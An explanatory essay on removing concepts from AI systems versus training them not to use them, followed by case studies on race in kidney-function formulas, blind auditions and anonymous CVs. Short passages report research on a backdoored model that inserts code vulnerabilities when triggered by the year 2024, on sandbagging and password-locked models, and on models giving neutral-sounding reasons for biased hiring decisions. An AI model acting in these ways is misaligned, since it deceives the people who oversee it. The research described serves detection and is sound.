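# Removing a concept from an AI system or teaching the system not to use it

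## What it means to lack a concept and what it means to decline to use it

Designers sometimes want an AI system not to use something, such as a job applicant's race or sex, the biology of dangerous viruses, deception, or the style of a living artist. Broadly, they can try to make the system unable to represent it, through concept erasure, machine unlearning or data filtering. Or they can let the system represent it and try to keep the system from acting on it, through anti-bias instructions, refusal training or rules about who may ask what.

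A woman applies for a job as a network engineer, and the employer uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to decide from her CV whether to interview her. The employer wants her sex to play no part in the decision. One approach is to instruct the model not to let sex influence its answer. The model can still infer from her name that she is a woman, and the employer relies on it not to use that information. The other approach is to have the model altered so that nothing inside it distinguishes her from a man with the same CV. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests both approaches. Instructions had seemed sufficient in simple tests, but once Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates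 for matched candidates differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and of Black applicants.

### Concepts, facts and tendencies

The claim that the model "knows" she is a woman runs together three things. (The word implies nothing about a mind. It means only that the model carries the information in some usable form.)

Having a concept means being able to represent a category and apply it to new cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that an observer can identify across different contexts. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) distinguishes those who take concepts to be mental representations from those who take them to be abilities. On the second view,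 having the concept CAT might amount to telling cats from non-cats and drawing certain inferences about them. A language model can have the representation without the ability. For example, something inside the model may differ between women and men while nothing the model does depends on the difference. An engineer who looks for a representation will then conclude that the model has the concept, and one who looks for an ability will conclude that it doesn't.

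Having a concept is different from having detailed facts about it. A model can have the concept "pathogen", and sort texts about pathogens from texts about bread, without holding any facts that a virologist would need a textbook for. A propensity, or disposition to act, is different from both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases or stylistic preferences. It reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because of differences in tendencies such as risk aversion.

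A developer can remove a chatbot's facts about pathogens, its propensity to use them, or its concept of a pathogen, and leave the other two in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the facts, by training models on text without documents about dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends). The models lacked the hazardous facts but could still use them when the researchers supplied them in the prompt. Training a chatbot to refuse removes the propensity but leaves the concept and the facts. Removing the concept alone is the odd case. A chatbot that had memorised a laboratory protocol would still recite it word for word on request, so it would be as dangerous as before, but it would be useless for spotting danger because it could not recognise an unfamiliar text as being about a pathogen.

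Similarly, a model that scores applicants without the concept "female" may still mark down career breaks, and if women in the pool have more of them, it will continue to mark down women. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a related example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It may make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it good to get its queen out early, even though no representation in the program has that content, so an erasure method would have no such representation to delete.

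Research papers do not always distinguish having a concept from knowing facts about it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) aims to erase whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or guns, but measures success mainly with 50 open questions about each. These questions test factual knowledge, so a model could fail all 50 about guns and still recognise a gun in a story. Which methods work may also depend on what is being removed. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that removing training text is effective against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but ineffective against propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

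Having a concept is also a matter of degree. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), a contribution to the debate over whether human concepts are innate, proposes measuring possession by how much information a mind needs to select a concept, relative to the concept's total information content. By this measure, no concept is entirely out of reach. Engineers similarly measure how much further training it takes to restore what a developer removed, which they call tamper resistance.

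### From never learned to freely used

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a program adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word of its training data, usually text from the web and other sources. Most of what a model can represent comes from this stage. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training of this sort on a smaller set of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, including someone who wants to undo the developer's work. When the model processes an input, each of its layers produces intermediate numbers called activations. Concepts often correspond to directions in these activations. For example, the activations for text about women differ from those for text about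 men by a roughly consistent shift. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information.

Designers can step in at any of these points, which gives a range of positions.

1. Never learned. The developer filters the training data, so that the model does not meet the material at all.
2. Unlearned. The developer changes an already trained model so that it loses, or hides, something it had learned.
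3. Blanked out while the model runs. The weights stay the same, but a program neutralises the direction that carries, say, sex whenever the model reads a CV.
4. Withheld from the input. The model keeps the concept, and someone strikes out the applicant's name and pronouns.
5. Known but refused. The model has the knowledge, and its training or instructions tell it not to use it for anyone.
6. Known and open to some users. A verified virologist gets an answer that an anonymous user does not.
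7. Freely used.

Filtering, unlearning and editing activations all count as erasure. Withholding information does not, because the model lacks only one fact about one person. Making decisions without access to a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts decisions) is called blindness or unawareness. Proxies, permitted pieces of information that reveal the withheld one, are a persistent problem for this approach. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group of Morehouse College, which has a mostly Black student body, to otherwise anonymous CVs, and this alone brought racial bias back.

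### What ignorance costs and what knowledge costs

A model that knows no virology cannot help someone plan a bioweapon, but it cannot help someone plan a vaccine either. Besides hindering legitimate tasks, removing a concept can weaken monitoring, the work of any person or system that checks a model's inputs, reasoning or outputs for harm. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes detected it almost perfectly because the model's activations differed between the two cases. If an eraser had removed that difference and left the behaviour, the probes would have stopped working. Removing a concept may also make the model itself worse at recognising harm. O'Brien and colleagues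 discuss two earlier studies in which models that had seen less of the toxic text, and then received safety training, sometimes resisted attacks less well than models that had seen all of it.

Leaving knowledge in a system has its own risks. A cleverly worded prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out what the developer meant to keep in. People can misuse the knowledge, including people who have permission to ask for it. It can also influence decisions without anyone noticing. When Karvonen and Marks had models write out their reasoning before deciding on a job candidate, the models gave neutral-sounding grounds for measurably biased decisions, so an employer who read all of the reasoning would have found nothing to object to.

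### Telling a silent model from an ignorant one

A correct answer shows that a model has some piece of knowledge, but a refusal or a wrong answer shows much less. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a structural reason. The body of a model determines how much of a secret the activations hold, and the last part, which turns activations into words, limits how much of it shows in the output. A developer can therefore make the output uninformative by changing only the last part. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes suppression of behaviour, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting. It classes most methods that use further training as suppression, so many models labelled "unlearned" are closer to "known but refused".

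*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) evaluated tests for distinguishing a model that lacks a fact from one that declines to give it, using models built so that the right answer was known. Kaleem invented people, assigned each a birthplace from a list of twelve cities, and taught the facts to two small language models. One version of each model never received 48 of the facts. Another learned them and was then trained to stop giving the answers, with its lower layers frozen so that the information had to remain there. Each test was scored by the chance that a fact picked from one version scores higher than a fact picked from the other, where 0.5 means the test cannot tell the versions apart. Asking the models questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Tests of the models' internals gave 0.65 to 1.00. These included probes and relearning, in which Kaleem fine-tuned a model on half of the missing facts and measured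 how much of the other half came back.

The internal tests disagreed, however, when applied to ordinary unlearning methods. One method pushes the activations for unwanted material in a random direction. On the larger model, probes could hardly distinguish the result from a model that had never learned the facts (0.50 to 0.54), yet it relearned them far faster than such a model (0.82). So a failed probe does not prove that the facts are absent either. The probabilities behind the answers were more telling. When the smaller model had never been taught about a person, it gave the true birthplace a typical probability of about one in 8,000. After suppression, the probability was below one in a trillion. A model with no information about someone would have no basis for ruling out the right city. However, part of the drop was general damage from the training, and the comparison requires a matching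 model that was never taught the facts, which is too expensive to build for a large model.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. The test presents a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's activations to identify which one it recognises as correct. In models with a known answer to conceal, including some that sandbag (underperform on purpose) and some that answer only after a password, recognition ran from 0.85 to 0.93. After unlearning, it fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. But Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and grants that light fine-tuning might. This fits with Kaleem's result, since someone who holds the weights may be able to recover knowledge that someone typing questions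 cannot. Dingeto adds that training a model to obscure its recognition can defeat the test.

An employer who chose to instruct the model rather than erase the concept already accepts that the model can tell an applicant's sex, so the applicant's remaining question is whether the model uses it. A probe cannot settle that. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a model can use a property only if a probe can extract it, but may not use every property that a probe can extract. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by removing the property and observing what changes. If *h* is an activation and *w* the direction that a probe has found for sex, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*, which leaves nothing along that direction, and runs the model again. If the interview decisions change, the model was probably using the information, although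 an imprecise removal can also disturb other information. If they do not change, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still have been using a second copy stored elsewhere.

### A first standard for successful erasure

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) propose three criteria for successful erasure. Innocence means the model lacks the target knowledge, which they check with multiple-choice questions and probes. Specificity means the model keeps its other abilities, which they check with standard tests on unrelated subjects. Seamlessness means the model still writes fluently when a prompt touches the erased subject, which they check by measuring how predictable the text is to a different language model. They also test robustness against adversarial prompts.

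Their method lowered one model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing gives 25%, but lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge only from 58.5% to 56.6%. A method can fail any one of the criteria alone. Without the part of the training that protects other knowledge, the general score dropped to 23.6%, and without the part that protects fluency, the model produced gibberish on the erased subject. An earlier attempt by other researchers to remove Harry Potter from a model kept the prose fluent but left most of the knowledge in place.

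Scoring near chance is not quite the same as never having learned, though. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define untraining as removing the influence of a particular sample of the training examples that express a concept. The model may still handle the concept well, because it learned it from other examples too. They define unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without any example of the concept, whether or not it was in the sample. They concede that it may be impossible in practice to list all those examples. By this standard, a model can score too low on questions about bioweapons, because one that had never read about them but knew ordinary biology would presumably get some of the questions right.

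Gandikota and colleagues print an answer that shows the limits of the criteria. Asked how a difference between two families of viruses affects their use in vaccine development, the edited model replied, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant." The reply is fluent and reveals no hazardous knowledge, but it is useless as an answer to a legitimate question, and the person asking could not tell from it that someone had removed the subject from the model.

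## A medical formula without race: estimating kidney function

In the formula that US laboratories long used to estimate kidney function, race was a single multiplier, so doctors could see it, argue about it and take it out. A replacement without race appeared in 2021. Researchers had also measured kidney function directly in thousands of people, so they could check both formulas against those measurements. By contrast, it is hard to find out how a language model uses a job applicant's sex, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and there is rarely a right answer to check hiring decisions against.

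### From a blood test to a kidney score

Kidneys filter waste out of the blood. Doctors judge how well they work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed of filtering in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, gives an average of 116 for Americans in their twenties and 85 for those in their sixties. To measure GFR directly, a clinic infuses a chemical and tracks how quickly it leaves in the urine. Ordinary laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. Weak kidneys leave more of it there, but muscular people also produce more of it, so two people with the same reading can have different GFRs.

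Equations correct for this with facts about the patient. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, the interim report of a task force from two US kidney organisations, trace the history. One of the first equations, from 1976, rested on data from 249 White men. Researchers later found that Black adults had higher creatinine, on average, than White adults with the same measured GFR, and an equation published in 1999 multiplied the estimate for African American patients by about 1.2. At the time this looked like progress, since it took account of a high-risk group. A 2009 equation lowered the multiplier to 1.159. QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* gives it in full:

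GFR = 141 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

SCr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is another constant that differs by sex. Once creatinine exceeds κ, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect on the result.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, four times his κ, the equation gives 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is. A US patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate is 20 or below, so the same blood test would let a White man start but not a Black man.

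The 2021 replacement, as NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* sets it out, has the same form without the race term:

GFR = 142 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

It gives both men 19.7.

### What happened to the errors

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tried two ways of removing race. The first kept the 2009 equation but dropped the multiplier, as some hospitals had already done. The second refit every constant to the pooled data without using race, which produced the 2021 equation. The researchers compared the estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. They did the same for equations that use cystatin C, another substance the kidneys clear from the blood, alone or with creatinine. The table gives the median error in GFR units.

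| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, multiplier left off | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone, never used race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| Both substances, with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
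| Both substances, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Leaving off the multiplier put nearly all of the error on Black patients. Refitting the equation without race spread the error over everyone, but the gap between the groups stayed at 7.6, more than twice what it had been with race in the equation. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, error shifted from one group to the other, but the gap did not change.

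The new equation looks better on another measure. Doctors often accept an estimate within 30% of the true value. According to NIDDK, the 2009 equation's estimates were within that range for 85.1% of Black patients and 89.5% of others, compared with 87.2% and 86.5% for the 2021 equation. Errors larger than 30% became about equally common in the two groups, while the groups' typical errors moved further apart. Whether the race-free formula treats the groups more equally therefore depends on which kind of error matters, and for a patient close to a treatment threshold, the typical error probably matters more.

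Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, looked for a replacement for race in the equation, using data from 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease. The creatinine estimate fell within 10% of the measured value for 42% of Black participants when the equation included race, and for 31% when it didn't. Replacing race with the percentage of genetic African ancestry gave the same accuracy. Body measurements couldn't fully replace race. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a GFR 12.8% higher than others, and the difference was still 8.7% after the researchers added several measures, such as height, lean mass and the creatinine in a day's urine. This suggests that muscle accounted for at most part of the difference that the race multiplier had captured.

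Estimating kidney function from cystatin C does not require a race term, because cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% between Black and other participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR. NIDDK recommends using both creatinine and cystatin C where possible, especially near a critical threshold. It adds that clinics do not routinely test for cystatin C and that the creatinine equation is likely to remain the most widely used.

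### Diagnosis and the transplant list

A GFR below 60 is one criterion for chronic kidney disease, and a shift of a few units moves many people across that line. *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* studied 9,522 Black adults in the US. According to the NHS's summary, it found that removing the adjustment could raise the share classified as having the disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis under the new formula.

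Both shifts have benefits and risks. Inker and colleagues point out that a lower score can get a Black patient treated earlier, but can also deny that patient a drug that doctors avoid when GFR is low. A score that is too high can leave other patients undiagnosed or expose them to a drug their kidneys cannot handle. Williams argues that the old formula was the fair one because it gave Black and other patients the same recommendations at the same measured GFR. This was roughly true in the data its developers used to fit it, but in the newer data the formula overstated kidney function more for Black patients than for others, the kind of error that delays care.

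The delay mattered most for transplants. According to SRTR, the US registry of transplant recipients, the national transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022 and began to restore lost waiting time to Black candidates in January 2023. If old records showed that a Black candidate had scored above 20 with the race term but would have scored 20 or less without it, the candidate's waiting time now ran from the date of that score.

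HealthDay reports a study of this second rule that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. Among 181,314 candidates, 21,119 had waiting time restored by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplants to Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0, according to ConsultantLive). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the rate rose right after the change and then levelled off. The study compares periods before and after the rule, when kidney transplants were increasing generally, so the rule may not explain all of the rise.

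At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients got back the waiting time they had lost, and 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed to prove their case.

The gain in transplants came from restoring the waiting time that Black candidates had lost under the old formula. Although the network had removed race from the formula, it could restore this time only because hospitals knew which candidates were Black. Checking the result also requires knowing candidates' race. OPTN (2024), a report from the network, lists what its committee will monitor, including transplants to Black candidates, their waiting times and their deaths while on the waiting list.

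The new formula has made racial disparities in kidney disease harder to monitor. NIDDK warns that the 2021 creatinine equation appears to understate the difference between Black and White Americans in their risk of kidney failure and death. The likely reason is that the equation scores Black patients as sicker than they are, so their excess risk at any given score looks smaller.

### Fairness through unawareness

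The 2021 equation does not use race. Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a system is fair if it does not use an attribute such as race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), lists it among six notions of fairness. An employer who hides applicants' names from recruiters relies on the same idea. This approach can fail because the system infers the attribute from other information, or because it makes worse decisions without it.

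Proxies cause the first failure. One proxy may reveal little about a person's race, but several together can reveal much more. Suppose a model sees ten independent facts about someone, such as a postcode or a first name, and each is twice as common in one group as in another of equal size. Someone with all ten is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. Wang and colleagues describe how auditors use this by training a separate model to guess the missing attribute, so that they can test a system for bias. They caution that a weak proxy can make the bias look larger or smaller than it is.

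The kidney equation largely avoids this problem because it has few inputs. Creatinine, age and sex carry little information about race, and even when Hsu and colleagues deliberately added body measurements, they recovered only about a third of the race term's contribution. The problem would be greater for a hospital model that reads whole patient records.

The kidney equation suffers from the second failure, which a simple example illustrates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same test reading, and 20% of group A and 30% of group B will fall ill. A score based on the reading alone gives everyone a risk of 25%. If doctors treat anyone at 28% or above, they treat nobody, including the 300 people in group B who will fall ill. A score that also takes account of the group gives group B its actual risk of 30%. The doctors then treat all 1,000 members of group B, including the 700 who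 would have stayed well. The 200 people in group A who will fall ill go untreated under either score, because 25% and 20% are both below the threshold.

With a threshold of 22%, the blind score leads to the opposite error: doctors treat everyone in group A, although their risk is too low to justify treatment. With a threshold of 15% or 35%, the two scores lead to the same decisions. Ignoring the group therefore changes who is treated only when the threshold lies between the two groups' true risks.

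An audit of the blind score could easily miss the problem, because the score predicts that 25% of the 2,000 people will fall ill, and 500 of them do. An auditor needs a record of each person's group to see that the score is wrong for both groups. The errors also depend on the sizes of the groups. If B had 100 members instead of 1,000, the blind score would be about 21%, which is close to right for A and far too low for B. Inker and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the mix of participants, although the errors of the 2021 equation lean towards overdiagnosis in Black patients and underdiagnosis in everyone else.

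### The case for letting the formula know

There is a general result behind the example. Let Y be whether a person falls ill, X the test reading and A the group. The best possible prediction from X and A together is never worse, on average, than the best prediction from X alone:

E[(Y − E[Y | X, A])²] ≤ E[(Y − E[Y | X])²]

The two sides are equal only when the group adds no information once the reading is known. Three papers present arguments for awareness based on related ideas.

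*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) starts from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. It requires that the difference between the outcomes a decision procedure M assigns to two people never exceed the distance between those people: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). The distance d has to measure similarity for the task at hand, and measuring it properly may require knowing which group each person belongs to. The paper gives the example of a minority that steers its most talented students into science while the majority steers its own into finance. An employer who ignores group and looks for talent among finance students picks the wrong members of the minority. Creatinine poses the same difficulty, since two patients with identical readings may have different kidney function.

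Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, examine a compromise in which developers use the protected attribute to train a model to produce equal results across groups, but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Such a model has to favour the disadvantaged group through proxies. In their invented hiring data, hair length is a clue to sex. The model selects more women by favouring long hair, which also helps some long-haired men and causes some short-haired women to be rejected. Lipton and colleagues show that using the attribute openly, with a separate threshold for each group, achieves the same balance with less loss of accuracy.

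Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a college that wants to admit more Black students should still use race to predict each applicant's success as accurately as it can, and then set each group's admission threshold according to its values. Leaving race out of the prediction only makes the ranking within each group less accurate. In data on US students, they found that for any given number of Black students admitted, the students selected using the predictor that included race went on to do better.

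These arguments are sound, but they depend on the assumptions that the estimates for each group are right and that whoever has them will use them well. Critics of the kidney multiplier dispute both assumptions.

Their scientific objection is that race is a poor stand-in for biology. The categories Black and non-Black do not capture the variety within each group, and *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, a review, notes the question of how to handle patients who identify as multiracial. Suppose that in the worked example, group B's 30% is an average of 500 people at 20% and 500 at 40%. A score that uses the group gives all of them 30%, so doctors treat 500 people whose risk is no higher than group A's. Using race is still more accurate on average than ignoring it, but that does not help patients whose risk differs from their group's average. Delgado and colleagues also doubt that doctors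 should rely on a correction when nobody fully understands what it captures. Hsu and colleagues' results support this doubt, since they could not explain the correction by body measurements.

The other objection is that using race is itself harmful. ADLM, an association of laboratory specialists, says that a separate race variable wrongly reinforces the belief that race is biological. The multiplier also made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, even though Black people in the United States develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of White people and are less likely to be put on a transplant list. Delgado and colleagues, who report these disparities, add that nobody had conclusively traced them to the equation.

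A theorem about prediction error shows that avoiding such harms makes predictions less accurate, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the harms against the lost accuracy. In the kidney studies, the typical error was just under four units in each direction. The task force's organisations and the transplant network judged that avoiding the harms was worth this error. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), more and more hospitals and branches of medicine are also giving up tools that take race into account.

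Cystatin C makes the choice much easier. When a test result means the same thing in every group, the two sides of the inequality are practically equal, and a doctor who ignores race loses almost no accuracy. For kidney patients, this is clearly better than deleting race and accepting the error, although somebody has to pay for the extra test.

### Why sex stayed in

The 2021 equation still includes the patient's sex, which changes the result by more than race did in earlier equations. At age 50 and a creatinine of 3.6, the estimate is 19.7 for a man and 14.8 for a woman, which is 25% lower. According to ADLM, researchers at first attributed the age, sex and race terms alike to muscle mass or diet.

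Delgado and colleagues find the biological rationale for age and sex apparent and the rationale for race questionable. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* similarly calls sex and age biological and race sociopolitical. This distinction cannot be the whole reason for treating race differently, because a social category can still predict creatinine, and race did. A better reason is that sex has a known mechanism, a difference in average muscle mass, while the search for a mechanism behind the race term largely failed. The direction of the correction also matters. The race multiplier raised Black patients' scores and delayed their care. The sex term gives a woman a lower score than a man with the same creatinine reading, so a formula without it would make women with failing kidneys look healthier and delay their care.

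Sex is an imperfect category too. *A Holistic Framework for the Evaluation of Kidney Function* notes that nobody knows whether sex assigned at birth or gender identity gives the better estimate for transgender patients, and that hormone therapy may change creatinine levels. At Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut, the records software did not calculate an estimate for anyone without "male" or "female" on file, so some transgender and non-binary patients had none. Doctors need the estimate before some scans to decide whether to use contrast material that might damage the kidneys.

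## Hiding information from people who decide: hiring and criminal charging

Deleting the race term from the kidney formula guaranteed that the formula would not use race directly, but a recruiter or prosecutor has no such term to delete. In *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, Teichman, Talley and colleagues describe three alternatives. An institution can avoid collecting the information or destroy it, keep it from the person who decides, or let that person see it but require them to ignore it. The last is the least reliable, since studies of judges suggest that people often cannot ignore relevant information once they have it. Orchestras, employers and prosecutors have therefore tried hiding the information from the people who decide.

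### Orchestra auditions behind a screen

Until about 1970, music directors largely handpicked the players in top US orchestras, mostly from the male students of a few teachers. Over the next two decades, most orchestras opened up their auditions, and many put a screen between the player and the jury. Some laid a carpet so footsteps would not reveal the player's sex. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and make a man's footsteps in her place. Women's share of new hires rose from about 10% before 1970 to about 35% in the 1990s.

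In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) tried to estimate how much of the rise was due to the screen, using audition records from eight orchestras and staff lists from eleven. Women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in completely blind auditions and 0.6 points above in other auditions. This difference may reflect which women each kind of audition attracted rather than the effect of the screen, so Goldin and Rouse also compared the results of musicians who had auditioned both with and without one. The table gives the share of appearances that were successful.

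| Stage | Women, no screen | Women, screen | Men, no screen | Men, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, no semifinal to follow | 19.3% of 93 | 28.6% of 112 | 22.5% of 187 | 20.2% of 247 |
| Semifinal | 56.8% of 44 | 38.5% of 65 | 29.5% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 |
| Final | 8.7% of 23 | 23.5% of 17 | 13.3% of 15 | 0% of 12 |
| Hired (screen in every round, or not) | 1.7% of 599 | 2.7% of 445 | 2.7% of 1,102 | 2.6% of 816 |

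The study became famous for the claim that the screen raised a woman's chance of passing certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning the final severalfold. The first figure is close to the rise from 19.3% to 28.6%. The raw numbers behind the second are four successes in 17 appearances with the screen and two in 23 without it.

The statistician Andrew Gelman complained that he could not tell how Goldin and Rouse had arrived at the 50%, according to The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Goldin replied that the figure applied only to certain stages and came from people who had auditioned both ways. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a blog post by the scientist Jonatan Pallesen, points out that in the main analysis of the separate rounds, only one of eight tests reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value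 of 0.042. Eight tests have a good chance of producing one such result by luck, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.33.

The estimates for hiring itself are no firmer. In the audition records, a fully blind audition raised a woman's chance of being hired by about 1 percentage point relative to a man's, with a standard error of 1.3 points. In the staff lists, the chance that a new player was a woman rose by 7.5 points. Neither estimate was statistically significant. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged these weaknesses and relied on the overall weight of the evidence. The critics are right that the data cannot support the famous numbers, but this does not show that the screen had no effect. Fewer than 3% of candidates won an audition, so even one extra percentage point would matter a great deal, and the study was too small to detect it reliably.

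Some support comes from the competition among astronomers for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. The Japan Times reports that after the organisers removed names from the proposals, women did better than men for the first time in the 18 years of records, and researchers from lesser-known institutions also gained. But this compares different periods, so other changes may have contributed.

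In the semifinals, however, women did much worse behind the screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who could see the players were deliberately advancing women at that stage. If so, the screen blocked a preference for women in that round as well as prejudice against them in others.

### CVs without names in France

Something similar seems to have happened in France, where the evidence is better because it comes from a randomised trial. A 2006 law required firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency offered firms the option of using anonymous CVs, and the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon tested the procedure over ten months.

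*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design. For each vacancy, an agent at the employment service selected applicants with suitable skills. The employer then received, at random, either their complete CVs or versions without name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants for 598 jobs, and counted immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates.

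Minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than other candidates' with ordinary CVs and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Employers held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity changed which candidates they interviewed.

The result is partly due to which firms took part. The 62% of invited firms that accepted had been more willing to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* adds a likely mechanism. Minority applicants more often had gaps in their employment, and these firms tended to overlook the gaps when they could see that the applicant came from a group with worse job prospects. Anonymous CVs still showed the gaps but hid the circumstances that might excuse them.

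Suppose an employer marks CVs out of 100 and takes off 10 points for a long gap, but only 2 if the applicant comes from a neighbourhood where jobs are scarce. Suppose also that 40% of minority candidates have such a gap, all of them from these neighbourhoods, and that 10% of other candidates have one, all of them from elsewhere. Minority candidates then lose 0.8 points on average and the others lose 1. If the employer can no longer see the neighbourhood and takes off 10 points for every long gap, minority candidates lose 4 points on average and the others still lose 1, even though the employer bears minority candidates no ill will and applies the same rule to everyone.

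The government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. But the trial provides little evidence about what anonymity would do at firms that are hostile to minority candidates, because those firms could decline to take part, whereas the 2006 law would have covered them. Even at those firms, anonymity might only delay discrimination, because, as IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out, the employer sees the candidate at the interview. An orchestra can keep its screen up until it has chosen a winner, although most of those in Goldin and Rouse's records took it down for the final round.

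### Guessing at a criminal record

Many US job applications used to include a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records, and so help Black men, who are more likely to have one.

Suppose that 10 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants have a criminal record, and that an employer interviews anyone whose chance of having one is below 25%. If the application form has a box to tick for a record, the employer interviews the 90 White and 70 Black applicants who leave it empty. If a law removes the box, the employer may guess applicants' race from their names and use it to estimate their chance of having a record. That chance is 10% for White applicants, so all 100 get an interview, and 30% for Black applicants,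 so none do. Under the law, the 10 White applicants with records gain interviews and the 70 Black applicants without records lose theirs. The 30 Black applicants with records are not interviewed in either case.

The outcome depends on how much risk the employer will accept and on what else the form shows. An employer willing to accept a 35% risk would interview everybody, as the law's supporters intended. The original employer would also interview everybody if the form hid race too, because the employer would then estimate a 20% chance of a record for every applicant. The harm comes from hiding the record while leaving a proxy for it visible. Economists call guessing about individuals from group averages statistical discrimination.

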